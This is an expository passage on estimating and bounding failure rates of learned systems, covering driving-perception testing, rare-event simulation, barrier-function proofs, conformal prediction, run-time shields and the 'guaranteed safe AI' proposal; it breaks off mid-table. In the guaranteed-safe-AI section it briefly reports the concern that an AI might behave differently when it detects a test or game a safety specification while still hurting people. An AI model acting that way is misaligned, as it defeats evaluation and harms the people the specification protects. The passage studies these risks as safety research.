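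Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, describe a way to move scenarios from unknown to known. Experts first list the conditions in which they expect a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to miss objects, such as when one object partly hides another. The researchers build these conditions into a probability model and use a statistical test to find scenes whose results are unlikely under the model. Experts then look for a cause, add it to the model and test again. One such scene showed cars loaded on a trailer but also contained labelling errors, so an unexpected result doesn't always reveal a new hazard.

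Developers cannot infer how much risk remains from the number of hazards they have found. They need an estimate of the share of hazards they have not yet found, or a long enough test in representative traffic. Putze observes that the binding part of ISO 21448 contains few requirements compared with other standards, so developers largely choose the statistical method themselves.

### Why image collections misrepresent the world

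Goldman and Tsotsos cite a conservative estimate that a camera could capture at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. People who build datasets usually choose some categories and fill each with images from search engines or their own cameras, so they tend to collect too many sunny scenes and people posing. An image that nobody has put online has no chance of entering a dataset taken from the internet, which makes w infinite.

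Goldman and Tsotsos report that classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, were much less accurate on new test images that researchers had gathered by the same process as the originals.

They also argue that bigger datasets will not solve the problem. The error in a measured accuracy depends on the correlation between whether an image enters the dataset and whether the classifier gets it right. In their example, if the correlation is 0.1, testing on half of all possible images is no more informative than testing on 100 random ones.

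The example exaggerates the difficulty, because such a high correlation is impossible when a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of all images. By the limit that Goldman and Tsotsos themselves use, a billion images out of 10²⁰ can have a correlation of at most about 0.000003. But even a correlation that small could make the measured accuracy badly wrong, so they are right that a large dataset alone doesn't prevent this error.

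Some developers can collect something close to a random sample. A hospital could test a classifier on every X-ray it took in a year. Those X-rays would be representative of the next year's if the hospital's patients and machines stayed much the same. Applying the result to other hospitals would also require assuming that their X-rays are similar.

### Dividing the input space into cells

The cell-based reliability models for neural networks mentioned earlier are an extreme form of stratified testing. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues estimate the operational profile from data collected in use and combine it with evidence of how often small changes to the inputs in each cell cause the classifier to make errors.

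Checking all those altered images by hand would be impractical, so the method relies on a pattern in image datasets, where images with different true labels are at least some minimum distance apart, measured by the differences between their pixels. This gap is several times larger than the changes researchers usually make when testing a classifier's robustness. If a cell is smaller than the gap, every image in it should have the same true label, so one labelled image gives the correct label for the rest. The correct label matters because a classifier can be perfectly robust and still be useless, for example if it always outputs "dog".

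The number of cells is the main difficulty. Even a 28 by 28 greyscale image produces about 10²³⁶ cells when each pixel is split into just "dark" and "light". Almost all of them will be empty, so engineers have to extrapolate their probabilities from the few that contain data. Engineers also take the gap between labels from existing datasets, which may lack the foggy or half-hidden objects that are hardest to tell apart. Zhao, Huang and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated underwater vehicle and describe this as a first step.

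### Detecting when the system has left its domain

A car can also check during a journey whether it is still within its operational design domain, and stop or hand over to the driver if it is not. A simple check is to use satellite positioning to detect that a car approved only for Germany has crossed into France. Other checks use out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs that differ too much from the training data.

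Suppose a share s of situations lies outside the domain, and the detector catches a share d of them in time for a safe response. If the program fails on all the rest, then

p_use ≤ (1 − s) × p_inside + s × (1 − d)

With s = 0.0005 and d = 0.9, the second term falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005. But if the detector also flags 1% of ordinary situations, about 96% of its alarms will be false, and stopping for them is itself dangerous. Goldman and Tsotsos add that a car on a motorway cannot pause its perception system until the images look familiar again.

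They also object that developers measure how well a detector works on collections of test images, which brings back the original problem. A developer can collect examples of snow or foreign road signs, but not of situations that nobody has thought of, so the value of d for those situations is unknown.

Such a detector also flags unfamiliar inputs, not wrong answers. If the training data included grey mattresses, the detector may raise no alarm when the program misses one. It also won't detect that mattresses have become more common, because each one looks familiar. The company has to compare frequencies over many inputs to detect that change. A log of 1,000 city obstacles would contain about 20 mattresses, instead of the 0.5 expected from the original profile. Chatbot developers face the same kind of change when users gradually take up new tasks.

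Measuring a monitor's performance on the road is difficult because its interventions change what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or overrides it. Later events usually show whether the monitor was right to allow a manoeuvre, but if it brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The developers have to reconstruct that in simulation, so their assessment of the intervention is only as reliable as the simulation.

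Salako and Muhammad limit each claim to a narrow set of operating conditions, such as dry daytime driving at city junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one version of the software. Data from a neighbouring speed band do not count towards that claim. Within one set of conditions, they find that logs which record failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead even assessors who try to be conservative to dangerously optimistic claims. The main analysis treats successive decisions as independent, which Salako and Muhammad acknowledge is at best approximately true.

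## How can simulation measure failures too rare to wait for?

In a simulator, engineers can choose which situations a system faces. A driving simulator generates a road, obstacles and other drivers, presents them to the driving software as if they were real, and works out what happens next. It can run faster than real time and on many computers at once, and a crash hurts nobody. Very rare failures still take too long to find by simulating situations at random, so engineers make failures more common in the simulation and then correct the estimated failure rate to account for that change.

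### The cost of direct sampling

The simplest method, direct Monte Carlo sampling, draws n situations at random from the operational profile and divides the number of failures by n. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure probability. Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

As with road deaths, the precision depends only on how many failures the engineers see, which is np on average for n runs. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. When p is 10⁻⁶, that is 100 million runs, which would take about 32 years on one processor at ten seconds per run. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule and adds that some industrial simulations take several days of computing per run.

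### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws failures more often than they occur, then reweights them. With P(x) again as the probability of situation x in use, and f(x) as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, any other distribution Q gives

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The engineers can therefore draw situations from Q, called the proposal distribution, and weight each failure by P(x)/Q(x). The estimate is correct on average as long as Q gives some probability to every situation that can arise in use and cause a failure.

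In the braking example, the program misses only grey mattresses, which make up one obstacle in 2,000. If the simulator makes half of all obstacles grey mattresses, each miss has a weight of 0.0005/0.5, or 0.001. In 1,000 runs the program misses about 500 obstacles, so the estimated miss rate is 500 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0005, with a relative error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need 2 million runs to get the same relative error.

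The ideal proposal distribution is

Q*(x) = P(x) f(x) / p

The ideal sampling distribution, Q*, produces only failures, and each has a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give the right answer. But engineers can't use Q*, because its formula contains p, the failure probability they are trying to find, and they would have to know in advance which situations cause failures. Practical methods look for a usable approximation to Q*.

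### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and moves step by step towards the member closest to Q*. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. Draw a batch of situations from the current Q, starting with P or something close to it.
2. Score each run by how close the system came to failing, and set a threshold that the worst 10%, say, have crossed.
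3. Weight those runs by P(x)/Q(x) and fit a new Q to them.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure, then draw a final batch from Q and estimate p by importance sampling.

The moving threshold is there because the first batch will probably contain no failures at all, which would leave nothing to fit.

Suppose the only random quantity in a simulated braking test is the error in the estimated distance. It follows a normal distribution, and the car hits the object if the estimate is more than 4.75 standard deviations too high. The probability of this is about 10⁻⁶. If the engineers adjust only the mean of the bell curve, the method proceeds roughly as follows:

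| Batch | Mean error sampled | Threshold crossed by the worst 10% | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 (actual failure) | 4.95 |

With 1,000 runs in each batch and 1,000 more for the final estimate, 5,000 in total, the relative error is about 7%. Direct sampling would need about 180 million runs for the same precision.

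Real traffic involves many random quantities, and failures may form several separate clusters. A single bell curve can follow only one cluster, so engineers can fit a mixture of several curves instead. For learned systems, the survey also describes using earlier versions, which fail more often, to predict where the final version will fail. This helps only if the final version fails in similar ways. Researchers have used the cross-entropy method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems and driverless cars, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

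### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed subset simulation to estimate how likely earthquakes are to bring down tall buildings and bridges, according to *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015). The method replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Let F₁ be the runs in which the car stops with less than 8 metres to spare, F₂ those with less than 5 metres, and so on down to F₆, a collision. Each set contains the next, so

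p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅)

If every factor is 0.1, then p is 10⁻⁶, but the engineers never have to estimate anything rarer than one in ten.

In practice, analysts use the runs to set the thresholds. They start with 1,000 random runs and set the first threshold so that the 100 closest to failure fall within it. These 100 runs are the starting points for the next level. From each one, the computer makes a small random change to the situation and keeps it if the new run is still within the threshold and passes a check that preserves the proportions of the operational profile. Otherwise it counts the old run again. Ten runs from each starting point make a new set of 1,000, and the closest 100 of those set the next threshold. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for each conditional probability. If the thresholds are too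 far apart, each step becomes a rare-event problem again.

With 1,000 independent runs, the estimate of one factor of 0.1 has a relative error of √(0.9/100), or about 9.5%. The squares of the errors add, so the error over six levels is 9.5% × √6, or about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 19 million runs to reach the same error as subset simulation with about 6,000.

The real error is larger because the runs after the first level are not independent. Each is a slightly altered copy of its predecessor, or an exact copy if the computer rejected the change, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Engineers allow for this by multiplying a level's squared error by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation among its runs. If γ is 3 at each of the last five levels, the total error rises from 23% to about 43%. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset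 Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) warns that the original Metropolis algorithm, a standard way of making the changes, produces very highly correlated runs when a situation has many random quantities. Estimates at different levels can also be correlated.

Subset simulation and the version of the cross-entropy method with a moving threshold both need a score that gets steadily worse as the system approaches failure. The gap between the car and the obstacle is often a good one, but it would not lead engineers to the grey mattress. The car stops comfortably for everything else, so there is no series of increasingly near misses leading to that failure.

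### Finding a failure without knowing its rate

Many testing tools only search for failures. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes one such method, adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to train a program by trial and error. The program controls things that could go wrong for a self-driving car, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise. It earns a reward for causing a failure but loses some of it for unlikely moves, so it learns to produce the most likely failure it can find.

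This helps developers fix the fault, but it doesn't give them a failure rate. A tool that makes the car crash in a third of its runs selects those runs because they lead to crashes. The probability of the most likely crash can also be far lower than the overall probability of a crash. Suppose the most likely crash requires ten moves by a pedestrian, each with a probability of 0.1. That exact sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, but if a million other sequences are equally likely and also end in a crash, their combined probability is about 10⁻⁴.

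To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to weight failures by their likelihood and cover all the important kinds. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that search methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) instead estimates the failure probability directly, because a method that maps failures well enough to estimate their total probability will also find individual failures and show which is most likely.

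### Making other drivers more dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic. They built simulated drivers from recordings of real ones, then trained a neural network to decide when a simulated driver should do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

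The weight of a simulated drive is the product of P/Q over every decision the other drivers make. If the network altered every decision, this product would vary so much that the estimate would be useless. The network therefore intervenes only at selected moments. The drivers behave naturally the rest of the time, so most of the ratios are 1. The researchers also trained the network only on moments with some danger of a crash, which excluded more than 99% of the time steps on a two-lane motorway.

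Feng and colleagues first tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of this motorway. With the dangerous drivers, it crashed in about 3 tests per 1,000, some 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. They also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, where the crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test. After weighting, the crash rate with the dangerous drivers matched this rate within the precision of the experiment. Reaching a 30% margin of error took about 91,000 tests on average with this method. Direct sampling took 190 million, about 2,100 times as many.

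They then put a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Reaching the same margin of error took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas direct sampling would have needed more than 20 million on each. That is too many to run as a check, so the evidence that the weighting works comes from the simulations.

Members of the same group have since tested a newer version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, estimate that this version crashes 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. In separate tests of 14 basic skills, it passed six. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it collided in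 79% of cases where someone crossed elsewhere.

Importance sampling is hardly needed for a system that crashes this often, because about 33,000 simulated miles would give a direct estimate with an error of 10%. For a car as safe as a human driver, a direct estimate that accurate would take about 33 million miles, so reducing the mileage would matter much more. In the tests, Autoware also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Its developers have since fixed this, so the estimated crash rate describes the earlier version.

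### Failures that the proposal misses

Importance sampling can give a wrong answer with a small margin of error. Suppose the braking program also misses every ladder, which nobody suspects, and one obstacle in 1,000 is a ladder. The true failure probability is then 0.0015. The test turns half of all obstacles into mattresses, which halves the share of ladders and leaves a 61% chance that none appears in 1,000 runs. If none does, the engineers would report a failure probability of 0.0005 with an error of 3%, when the true figure is three times as high.

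If one ladder does appear, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.0025, which is too high. The method is unbiased, so the average over many repetitions would be right. But a team that runs the test once will most likely get an answer that is too low, and won't be able to tell from the data.

In one variant of an experiment by Feng and colleagues, the network learned from traffic generated by its own current strategy, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Training on data from a fixed strategy solved the problem. The researchers knew the first estimate was wrong because they could compare it with direct sampling, which developers can't do when failures are too rare.

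A common precaution is to draw a share of the runs from the ordinary profile P, which limits the weights. If a tenth of the runs come from P, no failure can have a weight above 10. But every weight in the mattress test was already about 2 or less, and the test still missed the ladders.

The engineers can at least bound the probability of the failures they missed. In 1,000 runs they saw failures only on mattresses, so by the formula for a clean test, the chance of any other failure under Q is below 0.003 at 95% confidence. Since the weights are at most 2, its probability in use is below 0.006. This bound is twelve times their estimate for the mattresses, and reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many runs. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed to measure suspected failures, but not the number needed to rule out unsuspected ones. Searching with a tool such as adaptive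 stress testing can help by adding to the list of suspected failures.

### Does the simulator match the real world?

Even a perfect estimate describes only the simulated world. The weights depend on the simulator's model of how people drive. If a crash requires three unlikely moves by other drivers, and the model makes each of them half as likely as it really is, the crash gets an eighth of the weight it should. The estimate also omits crashes caused by anything missing from the simulator. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but left out conditions such as the weather.

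*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how simulated road users behave and move, and in which kinds of crash occur. To address these biases, it retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), some studies report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect the real world.

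Researchers can check a simulator by comparing its statistics with real ones. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of Mcity, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in five years of Michigan crash records. The mix of crash types also resembled Ann Arbor's. They had no real data to compare for traffic density, speed or waiting times at lights. They also designed the traffic model to reproduce real-world distributions, particularly for dangerous events, so part of the agreement may result from that design. A comparison with crash records not used to build the model would be stronger evidence.

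Even a perfect match would show only that the simulated people crash into each other as often as real ones do. It wouldn't show that they react realistically to a driverless car, or that the car's simulated camera performs poorly in the same conditions as its real one.

Engineers can test this more directly by staging the same situations in the simulator and on a track. Suppose the simulator draws situations in the right proportions, and let e be the probability of a situation in which the real car fails but the simulated one doesn't. Then

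p_use ≤ p_sim + e

If the engineers stage 300 randomly chosen situations both ways and find no such case, the 95% upper bound on e is 0.01. Even if the simulated failure probability is 10⁻⁶, the bound on the real one is then only about 0.01. They would need about 3 million staged situations to show by this method alone that e is below 10⁻⁶. Restaging only the simulated crashes would show whether those crashes also happen in reality, but not whether the simulator misses real failures.

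Near misses are easier to compare than crashes because they are much more common, but extrapolating from near misses to crashes is a further step, for which statisticians use extreme value theory. Engineers can also check parts of a simulator separately, for example by comparing simulated stopping distances on wet roads with measured ones. Such checks can justify more trust than 300 staged situations could on their own, but engineers must judge how much more. Liu and colleagues also tested two real cars on the Mcity track, one of them a Tesla that passed tests of two skills. They present these trials as a demonstration that the method works on real vehicles, not as a comprehensive test.

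## When can a limit on the failure rate be proved?

Tests and simulations cover only the situations that engineers sample. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many at once, including ones nobody has thought of, but only if its assumptions hold. The main methods for learned systems assume very different things:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set time | A correct mathematical model of the system and its randomness |
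| Scenario approach | A limit on how often a design breaks its requirements in new situations | Random samples from the conditions of use, and a design problem with a suitable shape |
| Conformal prediction | A limit on how often an error exceeds a margin | Past and future cases that come from the same source |
| Run-time shield | No unsafe action, whatever the learned program proposes | Correct perception, and a correct model of what each action does |

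### Barrier functions

A system's state is the list of numbers that its future depends on, such as a car's position and speed. Suppose engineers have a model that gives the probability of each possible next state. Following every possible path through thousands of steps is usually impractical. A stochastic barrier function, B, avoids this by giving each state a number that works like a danger score. It has to meet four conditions:

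- B is never negative.
- B is at most γ in every state where the system can start.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, B rises by at most c on average in one step.

To get a bound from these conditions, imagine freezing the system as soon as it becomes unsafe. Its score then stops changing, so the average rise is still at most c per step, and the average score after T steps is at most γ + cT. The score is at least 1 if the system became unsafe along the way and at least 0 if it did not. The average score therefore cannot be lower than the probability that the system became unsafe, which gives

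P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ γ + cT

With γ = 0.001 and c = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.002 for 1,000 steps. Over an hour at ten steps a second, which is 36,000 steps, the bound rises to 0.037. To prove that the failure probability over an hour is at most 10⁻⁹, the engineers would need c to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The bound also depends on which function B the engineers find. Suppose a robot has to stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane and starts within 0.1 metres of it. At each step the controller halves the robot's distance x from the centre, then a gust pushes the robot sideways by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If B = x², then γ is 0.01. The next score averages x²/4 + 0.0001, so c is 0.0001, and the bound for 100 steps is 0.02. If B = x⁴, then γ is 0.0001, c is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the bound falls to about 0.0001. Both proofs are correct, but the true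 probability is far lower than either bound, so a weak bound doesn't show that a system is dangerous.

### Proofs about learned controllers

In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) searched for barrier functions for neural networks that predict how a controlled machine will move. They divided the safe states into regions, calculated upper and lower limits on the network's output in each, and used an optimiser to find a suitable polynomial B.

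The method proved a 99.5% probability of staying safe for a pendulum with two state variables and a network with one hidden layer. With five hidden layers, the best figure was 49%. For a wheeled robot with five variables, the method proved nothing. The published values of γ and c give these results only if T is 1, so the probabilities cover a single step. Even in the best pendulum result, c was 0.005, so the bound on the probability of failure reaches 100% by 200 steps.

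The barrier function can also be a neural network, as in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022). *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) trains such a function together with the controller. The function must fall on average until the system reaches its goal, so c is zero and the bound does not weaken with time. If the function is at most 1 at the start and at least 20 in unsafe states, the system has at least a 95% chance of reaching its goal without first becoming unsafe.

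Kong and colleagues divide the possible states into cells and calculate how badly each condition could be violated in each cell. They train both networks to reduce the total of these violations. Once the total reaches zero, the conditions hold in every state. The approach is limited by the number of cells, which grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100,000 cells for five variables and 10 billion for ten. The method worked for systems with up to five variables.

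*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles much larger systems by considering only monotone ones, in which raising one variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Some traffic models are monotone because adding cars to one road never reduces the number on another. If more congestion is also never safer, the worst case in a cell is its most congested corner, so a few simulator runs can check the whole cell.

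They certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. These proofs cover every disturbance within stated limits, so they give a yes-or-no answer instead of a failure probability. Many systems are not monotone, including a car steering between obstacles, where moving further left may be safer or more dangerous. Alavi and colleagues point out that engineers can embed a non-monotone system in a larger monotone one.

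### Checking the model during use

All of these proofs depend on a model of the system, and the real system may behave differently. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks for evidence that the score is rising faster than the proof allows.

In the paper's example, a robot moves towards a target and, according to the model, slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on slips. With the largest permitted stake, a slip multiplies the money by 1.75 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.75. If the model is right, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.75 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 1, so the monitor gains nothing on average.

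Ville's inequality then implies that the money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the monitor raises the alarm at 100, it has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. If an unexpected slope makes the robot slip on half its steps, the money will typically reach 100 after about 34 steps.

The 1% limit applies only to false alarms. If the model is wrong about something that rarely happens but immediately causes an accident, the monitor will have no time to gather evidence.

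### The scenario approach

Engineers may have no model they trust but still be able to draw random situations from driving records or a simulator. In the scenario approach, they sample N situations and choose the best design that meets its requirements in all of them. They can then bound how often it will break those requirements in new situations from the same source. A large enough sample is

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

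- ε is the largest share of new situations in which the design may break its requirements.
- β is the permitted chance that an unlucky sample leads to a design that exceeds ε, so the confidence is 1 − β.
- d is the number of adjustable quantities in the design, such as the braking distances for different speeds.

Suppose a braking controller has 11 adjustable quantities, and the engineers want 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most ε = 0.001. They need 2,000 × (3.0 + 11), or about 28,000 situations. Testing a finished controller would take only 3,000, provided it had no failures.

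The scenario approach needs more situations because the engineers fitted the controller to the same situations they use as evidence. The more quantities they can adjust, the easier it is to find a design that works in the sampled situations but not in others. A tighter version of the bound treats each adjustable quantity after the first like a failure in an ordinary test. With 11 quantities, it requires about 17,000 situations, the same as a test with ten failures.

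The formula holds only for convex problems, in which a blend of two designs that meet a requirement also meets it. Neural networks generally don't have this property. Even if they did, a network with a million adjustable weights would need about 2 billion situations for the same ε.

Kong and colleagues avoid both problems by using the scenario approach to adjust only the last layer of the network that serves as their certificate. This makes the optimization convex and keeps d small. The method works for systems with at least ten variables and guarantees, with high confidence, that the certificate's conditions hold in all but a small share of states.

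However, the probability of failure can be high even when the conditions do not hold in only a small share of states. If that share is 0.1%, but the system passes through one of those states on every journey, the proof does not cover any complete journey.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for future ones. Suppose the braking program estimates the distance to 999 obstacles, and the engineers measure how much each estimate exceeds the true distance. They sort these calibration errors from smallest to largest and find that the 990th is 4 metres.

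If the next obstacle the car meets comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the last ten places, above the 990th calibration error, is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%. If the car subtracts 4 metres from every estimate, it will overestimate the distance for at most 1% of obstacles.

In general, with n calibration errors and a permitted error rate α, the engineers set the margin at the error ranked

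k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The argument doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or how the program works. The guarantee also holds for a poor program, but the margin might be so large that the car brakes constantly. The engineers can cover a whole approach to an obstacle, instead of a single estimate, by recording the largest error in each approach and ranking those errors.

The largest available margin is the largest of the n calibration errors, and a new error has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it if there are no ties. For a lower error rate, the formula requires an error ranked higher than any in the record. So 999 obstacles are too few to certify an error rate below 0.1%, and a rate of 10⁻⁶ would take 999,999 obstacles.

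This appears to need only a third as much data as a clean test, but the guarantee is weaker. The 0.1% is an average over all sets of 999 obstacles that the engineers might have collected, and their actual set may happen to contain only small errors. With 999 obstacles, there is a 5% chance that the true error rate exceeds 0.3%, the usual 95% upper confidence bound of 3/n.

The guarantee is also an average over situations. If a tenth of obstacles appear at night, the error rate could be 0.1% by day and 9.1% at night and still average 1%. The engineers can calibrate separately for night driving if they have enough data, but not for every combination of light, weather and object. And if the mix of obstacles changes after calibration, the new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

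### Run-time shields

A run-time shield checks each action that a learned controller proposes and replaces any that could make an accident unavoidable. Suppose a learned driving program decides ten times a second whether to keep going or brake. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 30 metres to stop and travels 2 metres between decisions. If the program chooses to keep going when the nearest stationary object is less than 32 metres away, the shield brakes instead, because the car would have less than 30 metres left at the next decision.

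If the car starts with enough room to stop, it will have enough room at every later decision. The proof doesn't depend on the neural network, so it still holds after retraining, and even if the network proposes the worst possible action every time.

But the proof assumes that the car can stop in 30 metres, which may be false on ice, and that the shield has the right distance. If the estimate is 4 metres too high, the shield may let the car keep going when the object is only 28 metres away. The engineers could add a 4-metre margin from conformal prediction, so that the shield brakes at 36 metres. If they calibrated the margin on whole approaches, the shield would be too late because of an overestimate in at most 1% of them. The guarantee for the whole car is then

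P(collision) ≤ P(distance error exceeds the margin) + P(car does not stop as modelled)

If the camera misses a grey mattress completely, the shield can't react to it, and a distance margin doesn't help. The first term must therefore also include objects that perception misses.

Mazouz and colleagues built a controller that works much like a shield but adds a correction to the original action. It intervenes only in regions where the barrier function could rise too fast. For a pendulum network with two hidden layers, it had to intervene in about 24% of the 480 regions, and it raised the proved probability of staying safe from 91.9% to 99.9%.

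For the wheeled robot with five variables, the figure rose from zero to 95.1%. The correction also reduced c to 10⁻⁶, so the formula would still give a bound of about 94% after 10,000 steps. All these results assume that the controller knows the machine's exact state.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to obtain similar guarantees for far more capable AI systems. They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance, because testers can miss serious failures and a system might behave differently if it detects a test. Their proposal has three components:

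- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not

One example is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and to accept those likely to benefit health. For each sequence, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

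The proposal generally allows an AI system to remain a black box, as long as the verifier can show that the system or its output meets the specification. An untrusted AI could write the proofs, since a few hundred lines of trusted code can be enough to check them.

The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is accurate or that the specification captures what people mean by harm. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life. Developers could replace harm with something easier to measure, but a capable system might then find actions that satisfy the specification and still hurt people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties.

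They reply that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can include a range of possible behaviours, and the proof can cover all of them. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets regulators and the public inspect them.

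The formula is correct, but it needs a value for ε. If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, the guarantee after an hour is only about 96.5%. Showing by observation alone that ε is that low would take about 3 million independent steps without an error.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. But the system's own model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

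On defining harm, they reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They recommend starting with narrower specifications, for example by proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. This is their most convincing reply, because a narrow claim can be useful even if nobody defines harm in general. It doesn't show that the method will work for a general-purpose assistant.

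### What exists by 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the idea since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

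ARIA changed course in November 2025. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that building better tools for them made more sense than investing in specialised AI systems. In the May 2026 thesis *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new director, Ammann, reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to these tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

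The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where software is easier to model exactly than a road or a human body, and where formal proof already has a track record. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers when it ran on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have taken much more work for larger systems, and the programme hopes that AI can reduce that work.

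Ammann describes a possible later application in which a single certificate would cover a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller. In her thesis, such controllers for energy, transport and medical devices are still goals for when the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

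## How can the severity of a failure be bounded?

Most of the methods described so far limit how often a system fails. Expected harm also accounts for severity, but it can be the same for frequent small accidents and a rare disaster, as with the two braking systems compared earlier.

Suppose two AI systems each control a chemical plant. The first causes 100 minor accidents a year on average, each costing €10,000 in injuries and damage. The second causes no minor accidents but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an explosion that costs €1 billion. The second system fails 100,000 times less often, yet both have an expected harm of €1 million a year.

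Expected harm describes the first plant well, because most years cost close to €1 million, but it describes no actual year at the second plant. Beninson and Lindell's *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* gives an extreme example from a German reactor study. One accident would expose the population to a combined radiation dose of 420 million man-rem, with a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per reactor per year. For 25 reactors over 30 years, the expected dose is about 6 man-rem, although the actual dose would be either zero or 420 million.

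### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve shows the probability that harm exceeds x, for every value of x. If the minor accidents happen independently, the curves for the two plants pass through these points:

| Harm in one year exceeds | Plant with minor accidents | Plant that may explode |
|---|---|---|
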